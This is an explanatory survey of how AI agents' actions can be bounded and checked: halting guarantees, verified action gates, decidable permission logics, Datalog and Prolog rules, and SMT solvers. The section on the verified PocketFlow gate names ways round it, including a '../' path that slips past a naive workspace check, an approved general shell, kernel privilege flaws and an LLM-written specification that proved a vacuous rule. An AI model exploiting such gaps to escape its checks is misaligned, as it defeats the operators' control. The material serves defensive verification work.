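Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and propose building AIs from components with known properties instead. If each component has a property, and the ways of combining them preserve it, every system built this way has that property. Their main example is halting. One pass through an ordinary neural network consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always finishes, as does a pass through any finite stack of such networks.

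Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it produces a special end token, and nothing ensures that it ever will. Deployed systems therefore limit the number of tokens. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, and this loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter or a mechanism inside the model that forces it into a final state.

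They claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties, including alignment with human values, decidable. This is true if the inputs have a fixed maximum size, as in their neural network example. With inputs of *L* bits, a checker can run the system on all 2^*L* of them and test each output. Without that limit, halting is not enough. For example, a program could read a number *n*, run a given Turing machine for *n* steps, and make a forbidden refund if the machine has halted by then. The program stops on every input, but deciding whether any input leads to a forbidden refund would require solving the halting problem.

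Even with a fixed input size, 2^*L* soon becomes unmanageable. For an input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters, it already exceeds the limit of 2^80. Melo and colleagues therefore also propose a filter. A judge function that always stops examines each output before it takes effect and replaces an unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filter evaluates one concrete action at a time instead of predicting what the agent will do, and they acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge function.

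Halting and safety are different properties, and Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting does not make a system aligned. An agent could delete the customer database in a single call and then stop. It could also run forever without breaking a refund rule, if every refund it proposes has to pass a correct gate. The computation of each proposed action and the check on it must halt, but the agent's whole run may go on indefinitely, provided the filter examines every action and not just a final result.

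### Proving the gate for every possible action

A company that relies on a gate can try to prove that the gate works whatever the model does. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this by treating the model as a "havoc oracle", a procedure with no code that may return any value of the right type. In Dafny, the language and verifier that *Soteria* uses to check plans, the oracle is a method that returns an action and has an empty body. A proof can rely only on the result's type, so it has to hold for every action the model could return.

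The daily refund limit shows how this works:

```
spent = 0
repeat:
    amount = any whole number from 0 upwards
    if spent + amount ≤ 500:
        pay amount, and add it to spent
    otherwise:
        do nothing
```

We can prove by induction that *spent* never exceeds 500. The limit holds at the start, because *spent* is 0. If it holds before a round, it also holds afterwards, because the round either leaves *spent* unchanged or raises it to a value that the gate has just checked is at most 500. The limit therefore holds after any number of rounds, even if the loop never ends. The proof does not need to predict any of the amounts. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns one chosen program, written so that a proof is easy to find.

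Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small open-source framework for building LLM agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of steps, and the framework moves from one step to the next according to the action that the current step returns. They verified the loop that does this, for an interface with four types of action, and proved three properties:

- The agent reads only files under a configured workspace folder.
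- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a set number of steps.

The proof links a short abstract description of the permitted behaviour to a detailed model of the loop. Dafny checks that the two start in matching states and that every step of the detailed model, for any action, matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding effect. A rejected action corresponds to a step with no effect. Since every abstract step obeys the policy, every detailed step does too. Dafny then compiles the verified code to Python, where a small piece of unverified code passes in the AI model's choices. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted ones.

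The guarantee covers only effects that pass through this loop. If a tool can open a network connection directly, or if the agent can exploit a bug in Python or the operating system, the proof does not apply. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in April 2026 after going unnoticed for nearly a decade, that let a user gain greater privileges. Because of such flaws, they recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox. They also argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. That holds for actions sent through the interface, but a more capable model may be better at finding a way around it.

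The proof's usefulness also depends on whether the stated properties match the intended rules. In the published theorem, the workspace rule requires each recorded path to start with the workspace folder. If paths are compared as plain strings without being simplified first, "/work/../secrets" passes because it starts with "/work", even though it leads to a file outside that folder. The proof would still be correct, but the rule would not protect the file.

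Moon and Varshney found a similar problem in their experiments. They used language models to write the specifications and proofs, with automatic tests to reject specifications that were too weak. One of the agents retrieved documents from an approved list, but the specification template had fields only for file reads and tool calls. When the language model could see the agent's code, it left both fields unchanged because document retrieval fitted neither. The statement "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because the specification recorded no tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed all the tests, although it did not restrict which documents the agent could retrieve. When the language model could not see the code, it treated each retrieval as a tool call, so the proof did cover the list of documents.

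Truthfulness and manipulation are outside the method's scope because they depend on what the agent's words mean. Moon and Varshney note that a framework that offers a general command shell reduces the guarantee to that one tool. If the shell is on the approved list, the proof shows that the agent calls only approved tools, but the agent can still use the shell to run any command the operating system accepts.

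## Which languages for permissions can always be decided?

A prover can run forever on the rule that every agent has a sub-agent, but not on the rule that any sub-agent of an agent is also an agent. A company can therefore guarantee that its checks finish by choosing a language that cannot express rules like the first. Several such languages exist, and they restrict rules in different ways and differ widely in how long a check may take.

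### Policies as first-order formulas

Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, looked for a part of first-order logic that can express real policies and still give quick answers. Each of their policies has the form "for all x₁ to xₘ, if f, then t may do t′", or the same with "may not". The condition f can be any first-order formula. A separate formula, the environment, states facts such as "Alice is a librarian" and never mentions permissions. The policy "only librarians may edit the catalog" becomes:

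```
for every x:  if not Librarian(x), then not Permitted(x, edit catalog)
for every x:  if Librarian(x), then Permitted(x, edit catalog)
```

The English sentence may mean both lines or only the first, and the author has to choose. A policy set permits an action if the policies and the environment together imply the permission, and forbids it if they imply the opposite. If they imply neither, the policies do not regulate the action.

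In this setting, deciding whether even a single action is permitted means checking validity, because the environment may leave some facts open. Suppose one policy lets Alice cry if she is happy and another lets her cry if she is not. Together they imply that she may cry, even if nobody has recorded whether she is happy. An engine that only fills in recorded values would lack the value it needs to apply either policy.

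Conflicts also work differently here than in Cedar, where a forbid overrides a permit. In first-order logic, a permission and a prohibition for the same action contradict each other. Because a contradiction implies every statement, a single conflict would make every action both permitted and forbidden, so a company has to check that its policies are consistent before it relies on any other answer.

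If the condition f can be any first-order formula, no program can answer every question about what is permitted, even for a single policy. For example, the policy "if f, then Alice may read", where f does not mention permissions, implies that Alice may read exactly when f is valid. If f is false under some interpretation, the policy still holds when that interpretation is changed so that Alice may not read, so the permission does not follow. A program that could answer every such question would therefore decide first-order validity, which no program can do. Halpern and Weissman show that the problem is undecidable even when f switches only once between "for every" and "there exists" and contains no predicate except *Permitted*.

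A language without "there exists" can still be undecidable if it has functions. Two "for every" variables and one function with a single argument, such as sub(x), are enough to make it so.

Real policies seem to need less. Halpern and Weissman collected policies from libraries of all sizes and from United States law on Social Security and medical privacy, and found that they could write all of them with "for every" alone. For example, "Anyone who is accompanied by a librarian may enter the stacks" means the same as "for every x and y, if y is a librarian and accompanies x, then x may enter the stacks", so it doesn't need "there exists a librarian". The trouble comes from rules that conclude that something exists, not from rules that only require it as a condition.

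### Why a few objects are enough

Satisfiability is decidable for formulas that contain no functions and place every "there exists" before every "for every". The formulas may contain constants, which name particular objects. They make up the Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey fragment. Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel proved the result in 1928, and Frank Ramsey extended it to formulas with equality in 1930.

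The proof shows that if such a formula is true in any domain, even an infinite one, it is also true in a small one. The small domain contains only the objects from the original domain that the constants name, and one suitable object for each "there exists". The "there exists" statements remain true because their objects are still there, and the "for every" statements remain true because they were true of all the original objects. Since there are no functions, no part of the formula refers to an object that was left out. So if a program finds no small domain in which the formula is true, the formula is unsatisfiable.

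Under the earlier rules, delegation passes along chains and no agent may delegate to itself. We add that the planner may delegate to the worker, and the worker to the auditor. We want to check whether it follows that no two agents can delegate to each other. The negation of this claim is that there are agents e₁ and e₂, each of which may delegate to the other. With three constants and two uses of "there exists", we only need to consider models with at most five objects.

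The program can now ground the rules, which means replacing each rule with its instances for these five agents. The chain rule has three variables, so it has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 instances, and the rule against self-delegation has 5. Together they contain only 25 different yes-or-no statements of the form "x may delegate to y", and a program can test combinations of these without any quantifiers. Two instances are enough here. With x = e₁, y = e₂ and z = e₁, the chain rule implies that e₁ may delegate to itself, which the other rule forbids. The claim therefore holds in companies of every size, including infinite ones, although the program checked only five agents.

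The argument fails if we add the rule that every agent has some agent it may delegate to, because the deleted objects might include an agent's only delegate.

Whether a sentence fits the fragment also depends on whether it is a rule or a claim, because the checker negates claims. "Every order has an agent that may approve it" does not fit as a rule, but it fits as a claim because its negation is "There is an order that no agent may approve." "Some agent may approve every order" fits as a rule but not as a claim.

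A language that declares types can allow some functions and remain decidable. Suppose every order has a customer and every customer has a country, and no function leads from countries or customers back to orders. Applying these functions to three orders yields at most three customers and three countries, so the list of objects remains finite. The function sub(x) is dangerous because it leads from agents to agents, so it can be applied to its own result indefinitely.

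A check in this fragment always stops, but grounding can produce very many rule instances. With 50 objects, a rule with six variables has 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, instances. Halpern and Weissman give the worst-case complexity for policies with "for every" and no functions. If predicates have a fixed maximum number of arguments, the problem is in Π₂ᵖ, a class slightly above NP for which all known algorithms can take exponential time. Without that maximum, the problem is complete for co-NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a proof of a "no" answer can be checked in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time.

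### Restricting how rules interact

Halpern and Weissman wanted to keep functions, because policies use them to describe actions, as in download(a) for an article a. Instead, they limited how rules can interact. A literal is a simple statement or its negation, and they call a literal in the policies bipolar if a resolution step could cancel it against another literal there. If there are no bipolar literals, there is nothing in the policies for resolution to combine.

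They add three further restrictions: the environment lists only individual facts, nothing mentions equality, and every variable in a policy is an argument of *Permitted*. A permission then follows from the whole set only if it follows from the facts and one policy alone. For facts E, policies P and a query q, a program needs time of order

```
(|E| + |P| · |q|) · log |E|
```

where the bars denote length in symbols. This is nearly linear in the number of policies and facts.

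Their language Lithium relaxes these restrictions. It allows general statements in the environment, some uses of equality, and one bipolar literal in each rule. Queries still take polynomial time as long as few variables in a rule fall outside *Permitted*. Two bipolar literals in one rule can keep resolution from terminating. Suppose Alice may play, and anyone may play if their subordinate may play. The second rule has a permission in both its condition and its conclusion, so resolution derives that Alice's boss may play, then that her boss's boss may, and so on without end.

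The question is still decidable, although unrestricted resolution is the wrong method for these two rules. They contain no functions, so a program can ground them and stop.

Prohibitions can create bipolar literals that a policy writer does not expect. Suppose faculty members may chair committees, students may not, and anyone who is not on the faculty may nap. The first two policies would contradict each other if a student were also on the faculty, so together they imply that no student is. It follows that Alice, a student, may nap, although no policy about naps mentions students. Halpern and Weissman suggest showing such implied facts to the policy writer, who may know of a student who is also on the faculty.

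Definitions cause a similar problem, and expanding them removes it but can multiply the number of policies. In one example, a policy opens a shop's helpdesk to every adult member. The environment defines "adult" in two ways, one for each state, and "member" in three, one for each membership level. Replacing both words with their definitions turns the one policy into 2 × 3 = 6 policies, none of which has a bipolar literal.

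Halpern and Weissman believe that most policies fit Lithium after such rewriting. They say that their collection is "certainly not a proof of anything", and that they did not check extensively whether mixed sets of permissions and prohibitions can always be rewritten. But a program can quickly test whether a query is in Lithium, so a policy's writer can get a warning before deployment.

### Two fragments that allow "every agent has a sub-agent"

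Some decidable fragments permit rules that assert existence. In the guarded fragment, each quantifier must come with a guard, a simple statement that contains all the variables involved at that point. "For every agent x there is a y such that y is a sub-agent of x and y is an agent" qualifies, because "x is an agent" and "y is a sub-agent of x" serve as guards. "If x delegates to y and y delegates to z, then x delegates to z" does not qualify, because no single statement in it contains all three variables. Deciding satisfiability can take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. If predicates have a fixed maximum number of arguments, exponential time is enough.

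The two-variable fragment allows any quantifiers but at most two variables, which a formula may reuse. It can express the rules that every agent has a supervisor and that no agent may approve its own request. It has no functions, and it again cannot express the chain rule, which needs three variables. Satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete.

In both fragments, every satisfiable formula is true in some finite domain no larger than a limit that a program can compute in advance. A search for counterexamples can therefore stop at that limit. This also means that neither fragment can express the three delegation rules that only an infinite company satisfies.

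### Datalog

Datalog is a rule language from database research. Halpern and Weissman name six policy languages that build on it. A basic Datalog rule has positive conditions, one positive conclusion and no functions. The following rules say whom an agent may direct, with ":-" meaning "if":

```
may_direct(X, Y) :- delegates(X, Y).
may_direct(X, Z) :- may_direct(X, Y), delegates(Y, Z).
```

A Datalog engine starts from the recorded facts and applies the rules until they yield nothing new. Suppose the planner delegates to the worker and the worker to a helper. In the first round, the engine derives that the planner may direct the worker and the worker may direct the helper. In the second, it derives that the planner may direct the helper. The third adds nothing, so the engine stops. If the helper also delegates back to the planner, the engine derives all nine pairs and then stops. Evaluation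 always ends because the rules create no new objects. With 50 agents, there are 2,500 possible facts about who may direct whom, and each round before the last adds at least one. For fixed rules, the running time is polynomial in the number of recorded facts.

Analysis of Datalog rules has no such guarantee. When an administrator rewrites a policy, the natural question is whether the old and new versions grant the same permissions on every possible set of facts. For two recursive programs, meaning programs in which a predicate depends on itself, this is undecidable. The proof uses rules such as:

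```
cleared(X, Y) :- delegates(X, U), approves(U, Y).
cleared(X, Y) :- delegates(X, U), cleared(U, V), approves(V, Y).
```

These rules accept any path made of some number of delegations followed by the same number of approvals. They work like a context-free grammar, the kind that describes matching brackets, with each step of the path as one letter. Any context-free grammar can be written as a Datalog program in this way. Two such programs give the same results on all data exactly when their grammars generate the same words, because a path that spells a word generated by only one of the grammars would give different results. A program that could decide whether any two Datalog programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether any two context-free grammars are equivalent, which no program can do.

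A search through larger and larger sets of facts finds any difference between the programs that exists but never stops if there is none, as with leaks in an access matrix. The question becomes decidable if at least one of the programs is not recursive, although deciding it can then take triply exponential time.

Datalog's restrictions also limit which rules a company can write. Halpern and Weissman point out that basic Datalog rules cannot express a prohibition, so most systems deny whatever the rules do not permit. This default suits an agent's gate but makes rule sets hard to compare. If a hospital lets nurses park in a certain lot and federal rules don't mention parking, the default makes it look as if the hospital permits something the government forbids. Versions of Datalog that treat a missing fact as false carry another risk. Under the rule "anyone without bad credit may apply for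 a loan", an applicant with bad credit can qualify by withholding her credit report.

### Prolog, and why tabling helps

Prolog uses rules that look the same but works backwards from the question. It tries rules in the order they appear and checks conditions from left to right. Suppose the recursive rule for *may_direct* comes first. To find out whether the planner may direct the auditor, Prolog first has to find someone the planner may direct. To do that, it applies the same rule and again has to find someone the planner may direct. It repeats this until it runs out of memory, without checking a single fact.

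If the non-recursive rule comes first, Prolog finds the auditor when a chain of delegations leads there, but runs forever when none does. Putting *delegates* before *may_direct* within the recursive rule works unless the delegations form a circle, which Prolog can follow forever. A Datalog engine would finish in all these cases, so the looping comes from Prolog's search method.

Tabling keeps the engine from restarting the same query forever. The engine keeps a table of the queries it has started and the answers found so far. When an unfinished query comes up again, the engine uses answers from the table as they are found. Once no new answers appear, it closes the table and stops. If the rules contain no functions or arithmetic, there are only finitely many possible queries and answers, so evaluation always ends. But if a rule also counts the delegations in a chain, two agents that delegate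 to each other produce chains of length 2, 4, 6 and so on, and evaluation does not end even with tabling because each length is a new answer.

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses Prolog in a guardrail for agents. An LLM translates a user's instruction into a goal with constraints, and a second call turns the goal into a list of steps, each with a condition that must hold before it and another that holds afterwards. Before each tool call, a verifier queries these statements. For "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000", the plan is to check the balance and then make the transfer. If the agent proposes the transfer first, the verifier sends it back to check the balance.

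In the published example, the transfer requires only that the balance is known, not that it exceeds $1,000. The verifier also prompts the user for confirmation, so the user has to notice if the balance is too low.

The steps in this design are plain facts, and looking up facts always terminates. The framework uses SWI-Prolog, the Prolog system it runs on, to check the syntax of what the LLM writes, but a rule with valid syntax can still loop forever. If the LLM could also write recursive rules, the designer would need tabling or a time limit.

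Batole and colleagues tested the framework on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an LLM simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and the average time per task rose from 33.7 to 53.8 seconds. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the paper names GPT-o1 as the agent's model in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another. If three attempts at revision fail verification, the agent still carries out its latest proposed action, unless that action is to declare the task finished.

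### What an agent brings about

Access rules specify which actions an agent may take, but not the results of those actions, which often depend on other agents. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, illustrates the difference with two factories on a river. More than 100 grams of a pollutant a day kills the fish, and the upstream factory may release up to 60. If the other factory releases 20 grams, it ensures that the fish survive, whatever the upstream factory does. Releasing 60 grams only admits their survival, because the fish then survive only if the upstream factory releases no more than 40.

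A regulation that permits "any amount as long as the fish are not killed" could therefore allow up to 40 grams or up to 100. The same ambiguity arises when two refund agents share a daily limit. Shi defines separate operators for these readings, and for the weaker claim that at least one permitted action ensures or admits the outcome. A program can check formulas with these operators on a given finite system in time proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the system.

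STIT logics, named after "seeing to it that", describe choices in a similar way. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, study versions that also express obligations. These have operators for what an agent sees to, ought to see to or may see to, and for what is settled whatever anyone chooses. In one example, Jade and Kai cycle towards each other on a road where the law requires them to keep left. A formula can express that Jade ought to keep left and could, but sees to it that she does not. The logic can also express that neither cyclist can prevent a collision alone, but that they prevent one together if both obey the law.

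To decide whether a formula is valid, Lyon and van Berkel's procedure tries to construct a case in which it is false. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the attempts form a proof. Without further precautions, an attempt can go on forever. Their example is the formula "agent 1 could see to it that p, or agent 2 could see to it that q", for two agents with at most two choices each. This formula is false only if no choice by agent 1 guarantees p and no choice by agent 2 guarantees q.

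The search begins with one possible situation. It adds a second, compatible with the same choice by agent 1, in which p is false. Agent 2's choice in the second situation must not guarantee q, so the search adds a third in which q is false. Agent 1's choice in the third must not guarantee p, so the search adds a fourth in which p is false. It continues to alternate in this way, even though a single situation in which both p and q are false would have been a counterexample.

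Loop checking stops this. Each situation has a set of statements that the search must make false there, all of them parts of the original formula. A formula has finitely many parts, so there are finitely many such sets, and one must eventually repeat along any path. In the example, the fourth situation has the same set as the second. The search then stops extending the path and connects its end back to the earlier situation. When nothing remains to be done, the situations form a finite countermodel, an interpretation in which the formula is false.

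Lyon and van Berkel prove that the procedure always ends with either a proof or a finite countermodel. Their earlier paper, *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019), had achieved this only for a single agent. Earlier work had shown by other means that these logics are decidable, but a proof or countermodel also gives a user the reason for the answer.

They propose using the procedure to find out what an agent's duties are, whether a planned choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil them all. Suppose Yara has promised to return a hammer before noon, and walking would get her there in time. It does not follow that she ought to walk, because in one countermodel she drives and also arrives in time.

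The difficulty of deciding STIT depends on the number of agents. Lyon and van Berkel report that STIT without obligations is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several. These versions describe only a single moment of choice, so a rule such as "check the balance before the transfer" needs a temporal logic.

### The languages compared

Evaluation in the table concerns a single case for which all facts are on record.

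| Language | What it can say about an agent | Does evaluation always stop? | Does analysis always stop? | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Every agent has a sub-agent; delegation passes along chains | Yes, on finite data | No | No limit for analysis |
| Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey | Delegation passes along chains; some agent may approve every order | Yes | Yes | NEXPTIME |
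| Lithium | Separate permissions and prohibitions, with functions for actions | Yes | Yes, for permission and consistency queries | Polynomial if few variables fall outside *Permitted* |
| Guarded fragment | Every agent has a sub-agent, but not that delegation passes along chains | Yes | Yes | Doubly exponential time |
| Two-variable fragment | Every agent has a supervisor; no agent approves its own request | Yes | Yes | NEXPTIME |
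| Recursive Datalog | An agent may direct anyone along a chain of delegations | Yes | No, for equivalence | Evaluation polynomial in the number of facts for fixed rules |
| Prolog | The same, with functions and arithmetic | No; yes with tabling if there are no functions or arithmetic | No | No limit |
| STIT and deontic STIT | An agent sees to an outcome, or ought to | Yes, on a finite model | Yes | NEXPTIME for several agents without obligations |

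## Why do SMT solvers sometimes answer "unknown"?

A company that chooses a decidable language for its rules still needs a program to decide questions in it. Many checkers pass their formulas to a general-purpose SMT solver such as Z3 or cvc5. These solvers also accept many formulas outside the decidable languages, so they sometimes return "unknown". cvc5's *UnknownExplanation* lists possible reasons, including an incomplete theory solver, an unsupported feature, and reaching a limit on time, memory or other resources.

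### Guessing, checking and learning

According to Certora, which makes a program verifier, all SMT solvers share a general architecture built around a SAT solver. A SAT solver handles yes-or-no variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". It treats a comparison such as *amount* ≤ 20 as a single yes-or-no variable, without interpreting the numbers. Theory solvers, one for each kind of data, check whether the yes-or-no values the SAT solver has chosen can all hold at once.

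Suppose the shop relaxes its first refund rule, so that a goodwill credit of up to $20 may go to any card. An engineer wants to confirm that an order paid for with card A can never get a refund above $50 on card B. The solver receives the rule and the negated claim:

```
1.  dest = orig  or  amount ≤ 20
2.  orig = A
3.  dest = B
4.  A ≠ B
5.  amount > 50
```

Lines 2 to 5 leave no choice, so the SAT solver makes all four true. Line 1 requires a guess, and the solver first tries *dest* = *orig*. The theory solver for equality combines this with *orig* = A and *dest* = B to derive A = B, which contradicts line 4. It reports the conflict, and the SAT solver adds a clause that forbids this combination. Since lines 2 to 4 are fixed, *dest* = *orig* must be false, so line 1 requires *amount* ≤ 20. The arithmetic solver rejects that because it contradicts line 5. No other guess remains, so the answer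 is unsat and the claim holds.

If the engineer asks about refunds above $10 instead, the first guess fails in the same way, but the arithmetic solver finds a value, 11, that satisfies both *amount* ≤ 20 and *amount* > 10. The answer is sat, with *orig* = A, *dest* = B and *amount* = 11. The counterexample is an $11 goodwill credit to card B, which the new rule permits, so the engineer has to decide whether to change the rule or the claim.

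Theory solvers also exchange facts. Suppose the shop numbers its customer tiers, and limit(t) is the refund limit for tier t. A query contains limit(s) = 200, limit(t) = 500, s ≤ t and t ≤ s. The arithmetic solver deduces that s = t and passes this to the equality solver. The equality solver treats limit as an uninterpreted function, so it uses only the rule that equal inputs give equal results. From s = t, it derives 200 = 500, a contradiction.

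*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver built from little more than these parts and a module for quantifiers. The solver has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3. Each unsat answer comes with a proof that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the solver.

A formula without quantifiers contains finitely many comparisons, so there are finitely many ways to assign them true or false. Each conflict permanently rules out at least one assignment. The search therefore ends as long as the theory solvers always terminate, which depends on the kind of data the formula involves.

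### Numbers, machine integers and strings

The table shows which kinds of data keep satisfiability decidable for formulas without quantifiers.

| Data and operations | Example | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and uninterpreted functions | method(order) = dest | Yes |
| Whole numbers with addition and comparison | spent + amount ≤ 500 | Yes |
| Machine integers of fixed width, including multiplication | a 64-bit amount in cents | Yes |
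| Real numbers with multiplication | rate × amount ≤ 500 | Yes |
| Whole numbers with multiplication of variables | quantity × price ≤ 500 | No |
| Strings with joining and equality | path = folder + name | Yes |
| The same, with string lengths | length(path) ≤ length(name) + 10 | Not known |
| Strings with replacement of every occurrence | path with every "../" removed | No |

Arithmetic is linear if it multiplies variables only by constants, so a 15% fee is linear but quantity times price is not. Solvers handle linear arithmetic over fractions efficiently with the simplex method. Whole numbers require extra steps. If simplex returns *amount* = 2.5, the solver can try *amount* ≤ 2 and *amount* ≥ 3 separately, a method called branch-and-bound.

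Branch-and-bound alone can run forever, even though linear whole-number arithmetic is decidable. The equation 3x − 3y = 1 has no whole-number solution, but every split leads to another fractional solution, with ever larger values of x and y. A divisibility test shows immediately that there is no whole-number solution, because the left side is a multiple of 3 and the right side is not. A decidable theory has a procedure that always reaches a correct answer, but a particular solver may not implement one.

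Multiplying whole-number variables together makes the problem undecidable. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. By trying more and more values, a solver is sure to find a solution and answer sat if one exists, but it may never reach unsat if none does. The problem is decidable if every variable has a fixed range, such as quantities up to 100 and prices up to $10,000. A company can also avoid the multiplication by taking the order total from its records as a single number.

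Machine integers have a fixed range, so formulas about them are always decidable. The usual method, bit-blasting, turns each bit into a yes-or-no variable for a SAT solver. Ke, Wu and Li (2026) explain in *SCHWARZ* that bit-blasting can scale poorly for wide integers with multiplication, division or remainders. Their example is that if 0 ≤ t ≤ d and y₁ − y₀ is not negative, then t · (y₁ − y₀) ≤ d · (y₁ − y₀). This is a simple fact about ordinary whole numbers, but for machine integers the solver has to handle individual bits and numbers that wrap around. An engineer can't simply switch to ordinary numbers, because the proof would be unsound for a program whose behaviour depends on wrapping.

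In SCHWARZ, an LLM proposes intermediate steps for a proof about a program, and a checker verifies them. On one C program, every solver in the set-up timed out on a final assertion that multiplied a machine integer by 6. The proof succeeded after the system proved that the relevant operations did not overflow and that the machine result agreed with the 64-bit one.

cvc5's developers (2024) count strings, non-linear arithmetic and quantified formulas among the undecidable logics for which the solver has no termination guarantee, but call solvers "surprisingly effective" at them.

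### Choosing instances of a rule

A rule with "for every" applies to each object, and there may be infinitely many objects. According to Microsoft's guide to Z3, the solver is in general no longer a decision procedure once formulas contain quantifiers such as "for every". Z3 most often handles these rules by pattern matching, also called E-matching. Each rule has a pattern, or trigger, that contains the rule's variables. When a term that matches the pattern appears in the search, the solver adds the corresponding instance of the rule.

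For example, the rule "for every agent x, total(x) ≤ 500" could have the pattern total(x). If the query also contains total(a) = 600, the term total(a) matches with x = a. The solver adds total(a) ≤ 500, and the arithmetic solver finds the contradiction. Matching also uses known equalities. *Quantified Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Bjørner, 2025) gives an example in which the pattern g(x, c) matches the term g(c, b) because b equals c.

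The choice of pattern can determine whether the solver stops. Suppose each agent has a delegation level, and a sub-agent is always one level deeper:

```
for every x:  level(sub(x)) = level(x) + 1
level(a) = 0
```

The term level(a) matches the pattern level(x), so the solver adds level(sub(a)) = level(a) + 1. The new term level(sub(a)) also matches the pattern, with x = sub(a). The next instance introduces level(sub(sub(a))), and so on. A matching loop is a sequence like this, in which each instance creates the term that triggers the next.

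If the pattern is level(sub(x)), the term level(a) does not match it, so the solver adds no instances. If the query also contains level(sub(sub(a))), that term matches with x = sub(a), and the resulting instance introduces level(sub(a)). This new term matches with x = a, and its instance introduces only level(a), which is already there. The solver stops after two instances because each instance is about an agent closer to a.

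The second pattern can miss a proof, however. Suppose the company adds the rule that no agent's level may exceed 3, with the pattern level(x). The rules now contradict each other, because the sub-agent four steps below a has level 4. If the level rule has the pattern level(x), the solver finds the contradiction with four instances of that rule and one of the new limit. If the level rule has the pattern level(sub(x)), no term matches, so the solver never uses it. With pattern matching alone, the solver then has to answer "unknown", because it has not found a contradiction and cannot answer sat without showing that the level rule holds.

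*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) describes how solvers limit the depth of instantiation to guard against matching loops. Terms in the original query have depth 0, and a term that an instance introduces is normally one level deeper than the term that triggered it. In the example with the looping pattern, a depth limit of 2 would make the solver give up and answer "unknown" before it reached the contradiction, while a limit of 10 would be enough. Without the rule about level 3, there is no contradiction, and the solver would give up at any limit. Setting the limit too high can also allow so many instances that the solver times out.

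### Testing a candidate model

A solver can answer unsat once it finds a few contradictory instances. A proof in cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs*, for example, uses a single instance of its quantified statement, with Socrates as x. To answer sat, the solver has to show that every rule holds for every object, including those it hasn't checked, so it isn't enough that the instances it tried were consistent.

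Z3's second method for this, model-based instantiation, builds a candidate model that satisfies the instances so far and then searches it for an object that breaks a rule. If there is one, the solver adds the rule's instance for that object and builds a new candidate. If there is none, the solver answers sat.

With the earlier sub-agent rules and the false claim that a may delete, the solver's first candidate model might contain only a, which is its own sub-agent and has no rights. The rule that every agent may read fails for a, so the solver adds the instance "if a is an agent, a may read". In the next candidate, a may read but not delete, and no rule fails, so the solver returns sat with the same one-agent counterexample as before. Pattern matching on "x is an agent" would have looped, as unrestricted resolution did.

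This method can fail too. Like the earlier delegation rules, the level rule holds only with infinitely many agents, because each sub-agent has a higher level than the agent above it. If a solver builds candidates with finitely many agents, it will reject every candidate.

Program verifiers often turn off model-based instantiation, according to Shah and colleagues, and Sundance omits it. Verifiers are mainly used to find proofs, and pattern matching usually works better for that. Someone who analyses permissions also needs counterexamples, but when the rules contain quantifiers, the solver may answer "unknown" to a false claim instead of giving one.

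Some solvers may fail to answer a query even when the claim is provable. Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on 4,086 queries from programs that engineers had already verified with Z3. Within 60 seconds, cvc5 solved 95.3% of the queries and Sundance solved 90.2%.

### Insurance claims that always get an answer

*ATA*, the agent system that decides insurance claims, is designed so that its solver always returns sat or unsat. An LLM translates the terms and conditions into rules once, and human experts can correct the rules. For each claim, an LLM then lists the people and objects involved as constants and states facts about them. To decide whether Alice is covered, the system adds the statement that she is not covered and calls a solver such as Z3. It interprets unsat as "covered" and sat as "not covered".

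If the answer is unsat, the solver can also return the rules and facts it used. The system could then send a case to a human expert if, for example, the proof depends on a serious injury. If the answer is sat, the solver returns a situation in which all the rules hold and Alice is not covered. This may mean that the policy excludes her, or only that the LLM missed a fact in her claim.

Contradictory rules can also produce unsat. *ATA* allows rules that conclude that something is not covered, so one rule may cover Alice's claim while another excludes it. As with Halpern and Weissman's policies, such a contradiction implies everything, and the system would treat the resulting unsat as "covered" unless it had first checked the rules for consistency.

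*ATA* argues that the solver always terminates because its formulas have no functions other than constants, so only finitely many terms can replace the variables. This is correct for the rules the paper describes, which all have the form "for every x₁ to xₙ, if these conditions hold, then this goal holds", with no quantifier inside the conditions or the goal. Such rules belong to the Bernays-Schönfinkel-Ramsey fragment, which is decidable.

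Avoiding functions would not be enough by itself, because "Every person has an emergency contact" contains no function as written but causes the same trouble as "every agent has a sub-agent". The argument also does not cover arithmetic on dates or amounts, so the LLM has to supply a condition such as "reported within 30 days" as a yes-or-no fact, which moves the calculation out of the solver.

The solver must also use a complete method for the fragment. Pattern matching alone could still end in "unknown", but model-based instantiation eventually stops on rules in the fragment because there are only finitely many instances to add.

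An answer can be wrong even when the solver is guaranteed to give one. On 130 travel insurance claims, *ATA* was 73% accurate using rules translated automatically from the policy terms. Accuracy rose to 87% after its developers corrected the rules by hand, mainly by adding missing clauses and predicates and clarifying ambiguous ones.

### When a small change loses the answer

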